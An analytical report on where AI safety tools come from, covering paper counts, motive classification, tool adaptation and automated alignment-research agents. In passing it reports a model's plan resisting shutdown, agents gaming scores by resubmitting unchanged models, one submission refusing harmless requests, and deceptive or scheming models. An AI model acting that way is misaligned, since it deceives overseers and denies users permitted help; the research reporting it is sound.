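These fields arguably produced useful concepts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the categories from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to explain accident risks. Some of the techniques are also still used under other names. Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2023 to find the components of a language model that matter to an answer. It multiplies a change in an activation by the activation's gradient, much as one of the saliency methods multiplies a pixel by its gradient.

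Negative results can also save effort. Anyone with a trained network can run Adebayo's random-weights test, and a researcher who knows Locatello's theorem won't spend years looking for a method that needs no assumptions. It is harder to show that the warnings changed what most people did. Some years after Adebayo's paper, the radiology commenter believed the number of explainability papers was still growing exponentially.

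The best argument against giving up on any entry in Russell's list is that eleven years may be too soon to judge. Influence functions were 49 years old when researchers first used them on large language models for safety, and sparse coding was 27. Someone grading either of them after ten years would have called it irrelevant to AI safety.

The claim that research has not helped safety yet can excuse any failure unless its defenders say what is missing. Influence functions lacked an approximation of curvature that took little enough compute, and sparse coding lacked large language models to interpret. More computing power and larger models eventually supplied both. Inverse reinforcement learning still lacks an account of how people make mistakes, which further scaling will not supply, and the lottery ticket procedure still lacks a way to identify the sparse subnetwork before training.

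The case for giving verification more time is stronger. Proving that a language model is honest would require a definition of honesty that nobody has. But the sandbox a model runs in is ordinary software, and its designers can specify exactly which files and network connections it must block. Russell's group had proposed building AI systems on verified software of this kind, and engineers had already verified a whole operating system kernel, seL4.

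## Deciding whether a paper was safety-motivated

The grades for the 2020 list depended on which results counted as safety tools. How a tool's origin is classified depends just as much on which papers count as safety research. Of ten well-known cases, nine are undirected research under one reasonable rule and none are under another.

### Four counts of safety papers

Several groups have counted safety papers, and their totals run from about 2,300 to about 45,000.

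The newest count, from 2026, covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety, meaning frontier systems and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers as AI safety. The share of papers in that class rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), with one of that year's conferences still to come.

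The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, deliberately used a much broader definition of safety research, which included security and related concerns. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO found them with a classifier trained on this definition, and it warns that the classifier sometimes includes unrelated articles.

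In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups scientific papers into clusters based on which papers cite each other. They found 42 AI clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used terms such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning", then narrowed the list to eight by reading titles and abstracts.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They filtered 102,329 conference papers by keyword and had a language model check the titles and abstracts of the remaining 11,831. Of the 6,442 papers that passed, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

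| Count | What it is based on | Papers covered | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 classification | Title and abstract | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| ETO | Trained classifier, broad definition | AI research with English abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Toner and Acharya | Citations, then titles and abstracts | AI research up to 2021 | 15,197 | 0.8% |
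| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords, then title and abstract | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 to 3,483 | 2.8% to 3.4% |

The shares are hard to compare because the venues, years and definitions of safety differ. Toner and Acharya's largest cluster of safety papers has 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. The 2026 classification found only nine safety papers of any kind at its three conferences in 2019, when research on adversarial examples was growing fast, so it must have put most of that research in another class, probably reliability.

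### Why none of the counts measures motive

An abstract describes the work but often leaves out the reason for it. Roytburg and Miller had a language model judge each paper by its main topic. Their instructions excluded protection from ordinary cyberattacks, so the 2004 spam-filter papers would probably not count as safety research. The instructions included interpretability, so a paper that examined a network's internals only to make it more accurate could count. Keywords alone were even less reliable. In a test on 225 papers, they wrongly selected 41.3% of the papers they should have rejected.

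Citations show which papers a field builds on, but not why they were written. The most-cited papers in Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters are the first two on adversarial examples in deep networks, by Szegedy's and Goodfellow's groups. In interpretability, the most-cited paper is Zeiler and Fergus's on convolutional networks, and in reward learning it is a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations. None of these had AI safety as its aim. Toner and Acharya themselves thought that much of the reward-learning work was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

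They also had to use judgment about what counted as relevant. They dropped a cluster on language processing because they considered only about 16% of it relevant, although it included studies of how networks represent language. Probes, now a common safety tool, came out of that kind of research. For one cluster they kept, the report gives the relevant share as 81% in one table and 56% in another.

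Co-authorship is a better clue to motive, since people tend to work with others who share their concerns. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. But of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work matching both safety and ethics keywords. Researchers can also have several motives for a single paper, such as an interesting technical problem, a student's own interests and some thought about AI risk.

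### Papers tied to safety organizations

The 2026 project also searched the full texts of its safety papers for links to any of a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. The share of papers with such links fell from 56% in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 it could retrieve).

Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, because one paper more or less would move the share by 11 points. Across all years before 2026, about 450 of 1,350 papers were linked, or a third. The share has therefore roughly halved, while the number of linked papers has risen thirtyfold since 2019.

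The other 804 papers from 2026 aren't necessarily undirected. The language model chose them because their titles and abstracts dealt with safety, and many of their authors probably cared about it but had no tie to a listed organization. Others may have written about safety because it was fashionable. The search also missed about 10% of links, by the project's estimate, and could only find organizations on a hand-compiled list.

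A link to a listed organization doesn't prove a safety motive either. The list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, which all do a lot of research on general capabilities. But the figures do show that safety topics have spread well beyond specialist organizations, so the funder is a weaker guide to a paper's subject than it used to be.

### Four rules and ten cases

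Someone who wants to label a paper's motive could use any of these rules:

1. **Stated aim.** The paper gives making AI systems safer or better aligned as a reason for the work.
2. **Authors' other commitments.** At least one author had already published on AI safety.
3. **Funder.** An employer or grant-maker on a list of safety organizations, like the 2026 project's, paid for the work.
4. **Use.** Safety researchers later used the result.

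The table applies them to ten cases.

| Work | Stated aim | Authors | Funder | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, 1996 | Undirected | Undirected | Undirected | Safety |
| Singular learning theory, 1999 | Undirected | Undirected | Undirected | Safety |
| Adversarial examples in deep networks, 2013 | Undirected | Undirected | Undirected | Safety |
| Linear probes, 2016 | Undirected | Undirected | Safety if Mila counts | Safety |
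| Influence functions in deep learning, 2017 | Undirected | Unclear | Safety | Safety |
| Feature visualization, 2017 article | Undirected | Safety | Undirected | Safety |
| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | Safety, in part | Safety | Safety | Safety and products |
| Circuits in image classifiers, 2020 | Undirected | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Grokking, 2022 | Undirected | Unclear | Safety | Safety |
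| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | Undirected | Undirected | Undirected | Safety |

Nine of the ten papers count as having no safety motivation when judged by their stated aims, but only about half do when judged by their authors or funders. Koh and Liang's paper on influence functions counts as safety-motivated when judged by its funder, because a research award from the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI risk, supported it. The grokking paper does when judged by its authors, because they worked at OpenAI, even though they were studying why large networks generalize.

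The funder rule's results depend on which organizations it lists. Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind in 2023. Treating earlier Google research as DeepMind's would also reclassify the 2013 adversarial examples paper, the 2017 visualization article and chain-of-thought prompting as safety-motivated. If Mila were also listed, only the two cases from the 1990s would remain undirected.

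The author rule needs a cut-off date. Ilya Sutskever, a coauthor of the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, cofounded OpenAI in 2015 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Neither fact shows why he worked on image classifiers in 2013.

The rule about use is the worst of the four for this purpose because it would make the claim about undirected research untestable. Judging work by its technical content rather than its motives, as some safety researchers recommend, is a good way to choose what to read, but it can't show whether research without a safety motive produces safety tools.

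The stated aim is the easiest rule to check, but authors can omit a motive or add one to please a funder. A cautious reader would call a case undirected only if the first three rules agree. Sparse coding, singular learning theory, adversarial examples and chain-of-thought prompting pass, and linear probes nearly do. Developers now regularly use probes and monitor models' written reasoning, and both methods originated in this work. The doubtful cases are mostly in interpretability and training-data attribution, where the results have not progressed as far.

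### Chris Olah in 2016 and 2017

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, lists Chris Olah as one of two equal first authors. In November 2017 he and two coauthors published the main article on feature visualization. He was working at Google both times.

The stated purpose of the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* does not concern accidents or misaligned goals. The article opens with "a growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans", but does not say why. Its abstract is about getting better pictures by solving optimization problems. Google's announcement, also titled *Feature Visualization*, begins by asking readers whether they have ever wondered what goes on inside neural networks.

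Olah may have had an unstated safety motive. He had already argued, in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), that accidents in machine learning deserved serious attention, and understanding a network is an obvious way to prevent some of them. But interpretability was not among the five research problems listed in that paper (avoiding side effects, preventing reward hacking, overseeing systems that people can check only occasionally, exploring safely, and handling conditions that differ from training). Olah had also begun the visualization work before that paper, and co-wrote Google's post on it in 2015.

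Most plausibly, Olah had several reasons, and his coauthors may have had others. This makes the article poor evidence for funding people with no interest in safety. It is better evidence for giving safety-minded researchers freedom to follow their curiosity, because someone who already cared about accidents was there to notice how the pictures might be useful.

### Learning from human preferences

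Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with tasks for which nobody can write down a good reward, such as scrambling an egg. Their method has three parts that run at the same time:

1. An agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximize a predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
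3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, this is 73%. If the person picks the second clip, training lowers R₁ relative to R₂. The formula comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons and resembles the one used to predict chess results from players' ratings.

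With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. It also taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. When the group collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on endlessly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned about this kind of failure.

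The classification of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" depends on how much of the paper one reads. The abstract is about communicating complex goals to useful systems and reducing the human oversight they need, and doesn't mention safety. The introduction cites concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and describes being able to communicate our real objectives as a significant step towards addressing them. It also mentions that solving the problem could extend the reach of machine learning. A language model given only the title and abstract, as in two of the four counts, might well miss the safety motive.

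The other evidence supports that motive. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon cited the paper when it proposed a research direction for alignment. Yet the technique became a standard way to make chatbots useful as well as better behaved. Christiano and colleagues had already calculated that 5,000 comparisons would take about $36 of labor at the minimum wage, against about $25 of computing. A company with no interest in alignment would find that calculation just as useful.

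The label also depends on which paper is judged. Christiano's group wrote that its 2017 paper followed the same basic approach that Riad Akrour and colleagues had used in 2012 and 2014 to learn from human preferences in much simpler settings. The technique would probably count as undirected if it were traced to its earliest ancestor, as was done for the tools in the 2026 safety documents, but it counts as safety-motivated if traced to the 2017 paper, which made it work with deep networks. That paper is best described as safety-motivated research that built on undirected work and then became commercially valuable.

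### A test that ignores motive

Another approach is to ask whether work improves safety separately from making AI systems more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They also identified habits that make the first three rules unreliable. They argue that people label research by safety teams or famous safety researchers as safety by default, even when it would look like an ordinary capabilities paper with a different framing and author list. Grant applicants have a reason to describe their work as safety, and so do companies when they discuss theirs in public.

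Their test works as follows:

1. Collect the scores of many models on a dozen general tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. Find the single weighted combination of those scores along which the models differ most. Each model's value on it is its capabilities score. For 26 chat models, this combination captured about 71% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

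A correlation of 100% means the more capable model always gets the better safety score. Ren and his coauthors treated any correlation below 40% as low. They flipped safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
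| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | Resisting adversarial changes to images | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The capabilities score for the image test was accuracy on ordinary photographs. Ren and colleagues counted around half of the safety benchmarks they examined as largely tracking capability.

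The motive behind research is a poor guide to whether its benchmarks measure something other than capability. Research on adversarial images began without AI safety in mind, but its benchmark measures something that did not improve as models became more accurate. Learning from human preferences had a safety motive, but benchmarks of human preference mostly track capability, since people like competent answers. A funder looking for benchmarks that measure something other than capability would therefore favor the research on adversarial images, even though a funder who went by motive would favor learning from human preferences.

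The test applies to benchmarks, so it can't show that a particular technique does nothing for safety. A developer with more computing power may also put more effort into safety training, which would produce a high correlation even if the training worked. Ren and his coauthors left out transparency and hidden triggers because those areas had no well-established benchmarks, so the test doesn't cover most of the interpretability cases.

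The correlations can also change with the set of models tested. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40% among 26 models is compatible with a true value from about 1% to 68%. High correlations stay above the threshold despite this uncertainty, but those near it could fall on either side. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) had the same problem with safety benchmarks for AI agents. The correlation between capability and one measure of safety from misalignment was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across an expanded set of 40, and both uncertainty ranges included zero. Among models with similar capability, safety scores ranged from 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Capability alone can't explain a gap that wide, so developers' choices probably account for much of it.

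## How findings were turned into safety tools

None of the nine undirected findings described so far helped with safety until somebody adapted it. One hypothesis is that a finding becomes a safety tool only when the person adapting it is trying to make AI safer. This is partly true by definition, since a use counts as a safety use only if the user has that aim. It is unclear whether the work between the first paper and the first tool also needed people with that aim, or whether others did much of it for their own reasons.

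### The steps of translation

The work of adapting a finding has five steps:

1. Noticing: someone comes across the finding and thinks it might bear on safety.
2. Restating: they turn the original question into one about safety.
3. Scaling: they make the method work on models of the size that companies deploy.
4. Testing: they compare it with the simplest alternative.
5. Use: a developer applies it to one model after another.

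The least obvious way to turn a finding into a safety tool is to restate the problem it addresses as a safety question. For example, the explanatory post *Influence functions* restates the search for influential training examples as the question of which examples lead a model to ask not to be shut down.

The table shows who did each step. The people who noticed a finding were nearly always the ones who restated it, so those two steps share a column. An asterisk marks people whose main stated aim was something other than safety.

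| Finding | Noticing and restating | Scaling | Testing | Regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Amodei, Olah and coauthors | Goodfellow's group* | Security researchers* | OpenAI, in automated red-teaming |
| Feature visualization | Olah's team | Mordvintsev and Olah* | Borowski's group*, Casper's group | None |
| Influence functions | Grosse's group | Grosse's group, with a method from optimization* | Koh and Liang*, Basu's group* | None |
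| Grokking | Nanda and Lieberum | Li, Fan and Zhou (aim unclear) | Nobody, for a safety task | None |
| Singular learning theory | Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues | Lau's group, including Murfet | Ji's group (aim unclear) | None |
| Sparse coding | Bricken's and Cunningham's groups | Templeton's group | DeepMind's team, Kantamneni's group | Anthropic |
| Word-vector arithmetic | Turner's group | Anthropic | Wu's group (aim unclear) | Anthropic |
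| Linear probes | Burns's group | Apollo Research | DeepMind, Anthropic | Google, Anthropic |
| Written reasoning | Lanham | Google and OpenAI* | Turpin's group, Baker's group | OpenAI |

The hypothesis holds for everything in the first column but not for some of the scaling and testing. Companies scaled up written reasoning because it gave better answers, and safety researchers then only had to read it and check how much they could trust it.

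Koh and Liang are the clearest counterexample. They wanted to explain predictions, so they adapted the statisticians' formula to neural networks, made it practical to compute and checked it by retraining models. A safety researcher starting from the same formula would have needed to do almost the same work. The example is imperfect because a funder concerned with AI risk supported the paper.

Testing has been valuable whoever did it, though the results have often been unfavorable to the method. For example, *Concept Influence* reports that a simple keyword search can rival influence functions at finding the training text behind a fact. Approximations that leave out the Hessian matched or beat the standard version and ran more than 20 times as fast, but they got worse when the test data differed a lot from the training data. Grosse's group had favored including the Hessian, but it judged the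 estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than by how well they found harmful data.

### How long it took

The next table gives the time between the first paper on each finding and its first use for safety. The last column shows when published documents first describe regular use, though developers may have started earlier.

| Finding | First paper | First safety-motivated use | Lag in years | Regular use by |
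|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | 2022 | 2022 | Under 1 | None |
| Adversarial examples in deep networks | 2013 | 2016 | 3 | 2026 |
| Written reasoning | 2017 | 2022 | 5 | 2026 |
| Linear probes | 2016 | 2023 | 7 | 2026 |
| Word-vector arithmetic | 2013 | 2023 | 10 | 2026 |
| Feature visualization | 2009 | 2020 | 11 | None |
| Singular learning theory | 1999 | 2023 | 24 | None |
| Sparse coding | 1996 | 2023 | 27 | 2026 |
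| Influence functions | 1974 | 2023 | 49 | None |

The median lag is 10 years and the mean is about 15, but some of the dates are debatable. For probes, the table uses the work of Collin Burns and colleagues, who looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Barez and colleagues date that work to 2023 and list it among studies motivated by safety. If adversarial examples began with the spam papers of 2004, their lag is 12 years and the median becomes 11. The five findings in regular use took 9 to 30 years to go from first paper to documented use, with a median of 13.

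Seven of the nine first safety uses fall in 2022 or 2023, although the findings are up to 48 years apart. By 2022, language models were capable enough to cause concern, and more people were working on AI safety. The lag therefore mostly reflects how old a finding was when safety researchers went looking for methods. Influence functions did not need 49 years to mature, and grokking was not unusually easy to adapt.

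Some old methods also became more informative when applied to larger models. Grosse (2023), in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk about the Anthropic study, said that the interesting patterns appear only in models much larger than those earlier researchers had used. His group asked an AI assistant to think like a superintelligent agent and plan the production of a large number of paper clips. Its plan included defending its factory against attempts to shut it down. In a model with 800 million parameters, the most influential training passages had little to do with the subject. In the largest model, many of the top 20 resembled posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and a large fraction discussed an AI that pursues paper clips at any cost. Researchers could not have got this result in 2017, even if they had been interested in safety, because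 models were too small.

Published models mattered too. Cunningham's group tried sparse autoencoders on small open language models, Ji's group depended on the 154 saved versions of Pythia-1B, and Li and his coauthors used OLMoE's public checkpoints. The developers of Pythia and OLMoE let outsiders study training over time for any purpose. Researchers could study grokking with even less, since one graphics processor was enough.

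The median probably understates the true delay, because a finding from 2022 can't yet have a lag of more than four years, and findings that no safety researcher has noticed aren't counted.

### Why they chose the older work

The people who adapted these findings came to them in different ways. Nanda already had a method when he began studying grokking. AXRP (2023), an interview podcast, introduces him as a Cambridge graduate who had joined Anthropic to work with Chris Olah on circuits in language models. By the summer of 2022 he had left and, as he described it in *Interlude*, was taking time off and "poking around at some independent research". He thought grokking was one of the most fascinating mysteries in deep learning.

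Nanda and Lieberum posted the first results in August 2022, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. They argued that networks learn some tasks abruptly even with plenty of data, and that grokking happens when such a task is combined with limited data and pressure towards simple solutions. They tested this on other tasks. A network learning to add five-digit numbers made a separate jump for each digit of the answer, and it grokked when given only 700 examples. They then guessed that the smooth loss curve of a large language model is the sum of many small jumps, one for each thing it learns. If so, a study of toy arithmetic would be relevant to sudden capabilities in real systems.

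The safety argument became more prominent as the project went on. The post discussed alignment at the end, whereas the paper by Nanda and colleagues five months later raised the risk of sudden reward hacking in its opening paragraph. Looking back, Nanda valued the project mainly as proof that someone could fully reverse-engineer a network, and found the insights about grokking much less interesting. He also thought it had drawn many people into mechanistic interpretability, but was unsure whether that was good, since the field might already be taking too large a share of alignment effort.

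Roger Grosse explained in a talk that a model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it works, and that a deceptive model might try to persuade people of things that aren't true. Reverse-engineering the whole network seemed to him a very ambitious goal. Influence functions, which he called "a very old idea", offered a middle course because he could start from a surprising answer and look for the training text behind it. To compute them, his group first tried EK-FAC as a naive baseline. The method came from optimization, where Grosse had helped invent K-FAC, and it was so fast that they did not expect it to be accurate.

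The project's influence scores had suggested that models learn a fact only in the order the training text gives it. Owain Evans and colleagues later tested this more strictly by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts in one order and asking for them in the other. According to Grosse, the model did essentially no better than chance.

Grosse also said he wanted to apply the method to fine-tuning next. If a model starts scheming against people, he expects the cause to be an unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it published the 2023 study, noting that its own alignment methods rely on fine-tuning. Grosse now offers to supervise trainees on this kind of question, and his MATS program page, *Roger Grosse*, lists emergent misalignment as a possible subject.

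Bricken's group at Anthropic found circuits hard to read because individual units had several meanings. The group considered building networks without such units, and also taking apart the activations of ordinary networks. It ruled out the first approach after finding counterexamples. For the second, standard sparse coding algorithms seemed likely to find structure that the network did not use. The group settled on sparse autoencoders partly because they are a weak method, and so less likely to recover features that the network itself could not have recovered.

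The founders of Timaeus also began with a problem, the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. One founder, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, already worked on a theory that predicts abrupt changes.

In these accounts, turning the findings into safety tools took technical background as well as a safety purpose. Grosse had worked on optimization, Murfet knew the relevant geometry, and Nanda had learned circuit analysis from the people who developed it. Someone with the same safety concerns but none of this background would have had trouble seeing how the older work could be used.

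### Whether translation is becoming cheap

If turning findings into safety tools depends on a few people with the right mix of skills, AI agents that can read the literature and run experiments might change how often it happens. Zhang, Sleight and Benton described one such agent in *A3* (2026), which fine-tunes a language model to reduce a chosen safety failure with little human help. The following month, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented agents working on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that those agents outperformed human researchers.

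A broader test came in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix. These were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in text the model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The models to be repaired were small open ones with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the work went as follows:

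1. Four agents surveyed the literature and wrote a recipe for each method they found.
2. Five other agents each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared the results before trying again, for up to 48 hours.

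On each benchmark, a method closes some share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall, so agents could not succeed by improving only on the easy benchmark.

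For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours for each idea. They supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Running the model costs about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, so one human idea cost up to $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the graphics processors.

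The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and his coauthors acknowledge. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, and few methods in machine learning work on the first try. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

A revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), dropped "reliably" from the title and said that the methods "largely" preserved the models' abilities. This caution is justified because scores for following instructions fell with all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check on general abilities missed these drops because it could detect only falls of about 11 to 13 points.

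### Where the agents' ideas came from

The agents relied mostly on published methods. Against sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues that used synthetic data for the same purpose. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly a 2023 method called DPO that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Against jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to an activation direction that controls refusal, which Andy Arditi and colleagues had identified in 2024. Against deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both centered on training the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure.

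Only some of these methods come from safety research. Chen and colleagues tested which ones mattered for reducing sycophancy by forbidding some of them. With every method allowed, the agents closed 26.4% of the gap. With only ordinary supervised training, they closed 4.5%, even though they had complete freedom over the training data. Allowing them to train the model to match a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. This is a form of distillation, which began without a safety aim. Most of the remaining improvement seems to have come from activation steering, which descends from word-vector arithmetic. The agents used it to make the frozen copy less sycophantic before training the model to match it. In this experiment, which covered one failure in one model, the agents' advantage came largely from techniques that grew out of research not motivated by safety.

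The literature survey seems to have helped. Agents without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap with a survey and 20.7% without one, although each figure comes from a single run. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. When a judge rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the winning methods did better than the usual ones in simulated conversations about power seeking but worse in those about sycophancy.

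For failures that people can already measure, scaling and testing have become easy. But people, rather than the agents, still chose the ten failures, defined each as a specific behavior and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before admitting a benchmark. The results depended heavily on this preparation. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On the two benchmarks they had not seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). In a separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission had become safer partly by refusing harmless requests. It failed only because the researchers had anticipated this and set a limit on refusals.

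The agents also surveyed a narrow range of research, covering the failure itself, general methods of safety training and closely related recent work. None of them had to recognize that a model of the visual cortex might help to interpret a language model, so the study provides little evidence about whether agents can find useful work that nobody has connected with safety.

A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating, in most cases because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts and warn that an agent trying harder to evade detection could do more damage.

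They also tried the approach on a commercial model, giving Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to create training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the alignment measure, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the measure covered only the ten failures.

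All ten tasks were about changing what a model does. To improve a tool for inspecting models, agents would need a model whose hidden aim people already know, like the one Marks and his colleagues built for their audit. People would first have to choose the aim to hide, but agents could then try hundreds of inspection methods on the model in a few days.

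## Estimates of the outside contribution and what they imply

Nobody has measured the total contribution of outside research to AI safety. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tried to estimate it in a 2020 post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. A common argument for joining the field was that hardly anyone worked in it, and in 2017 the careers organization 80,000 Hours put the number at fewer than 100 people worldwide. Such figures had helped persuade Leech, but he came to think they were too low because they left out academics working on neighboring problems. He concluded that those academics' contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as the dedicated safety community's.

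### The 2020 formula

Leech counted as safety work anything that helps people control an AI system with general abilities. His formula for the share of academic AI research that does so is

SR = C × CS × SL + S × SL.

- C is the share of AI work aimed at making systems more capable.
- S is the share aimed at short-term safety, such as making today's systems reliable.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
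- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning control of far more advanced systems.

In the first product, a capabilities paper has to help make current systems safe, and that help has to carry over to advanced ones. A paper already about short-term safety only has to meet the second condition.

Leech multiplied this share by the number of academics working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000. He then cut the result by 80% because he assumed that neighboring academic work contributes that much less to alignment, per unit, than work aimed at it.

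Leech put his own values in a spreadsheet and told readers to substitute theirs. The values below are illustrative, not his. If C is 80%, CS is 10%, S is 5% and SL is 20%, the two products are 1.6% and 1%, so 2.6% of academic AI research is relevant to long-term safety. Applied to 90,000 academics, that is about 2,340 people, equivalent after the discount to about 470 dedicated safety researchers. For comparison, Leech cited a review that covered about 110 AI safety researchers who published in 2019, and a mailing list of 400 people, most of them junior.

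SL multiplies both terms, so halving it halves the estimate. If controlling very advanced systems has little to do with making today's systems reliable, SL is close to zero and so is the outside contribution, as Leech accepted. The tools developers use in 2026 can't show whether this is true, because developers use them on current models.

Capabilities research accounts for 1.6 of the 2.6 percentage points in the illustration. One reader objected that most mainstream AI research is neutral between safety and capabilities or favors capabilities, whereas almost everything the dedicated safety community does favors safety. A count of helpful researchers leaves out any harm the same people do.

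In other ways Leech's estimate was conservative. He left out companies, social scientists and the university centers best known for safety work, and he gave academia no credit for its senior supervisors, its influence on policy or its access to government money. He was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in any particular figure, and he later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

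### How much it matters to aim at the problem

The discount reflects the difference between research aimed at a problem and research on related topics, and the most important replies were about its size. Buck Shlegeris, who later led the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought alignment probably needs focused attention. He credited the dedicated community with about 70% of the value-weighted work, which he said implied a discount much larger than 80%.

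As an illustration, suppose outsiders did 30% of the work and the dedicated community did the other 70%, so that outsiders did three-sevenths as much as the community. If the community had 110 people, the 2,340 outsiders together did the work of about 47 dedicated researchers, a discount of 98%. If it had 400 people, the outsiders did the work of about 171, a discount of 93%.

Vojta Kovařík, whom Leech thanked for comments on the post, asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher doesn't know that AI might threaten humanity's survival. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but 98% would not have surprised him much.

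| Discount | Basis | Dedicated researchers equal to 2,340 outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Kovařík's low figure | 2,106 |
| 80% | Leech's assumption | 468 |
| 93% | Shlegeris's 70%, with 400 dedicated researchers | 171 |
| 98% | Kovařík's high figure, or Shlegeris's 70% with 110 dedicated researchers | 47 |

The values in the last column vary 45-fold, and none of the discounts is based on measurement. Leech said he would welcome any proxy for productivity that could replace his headcount. Shlegeris himself gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions.

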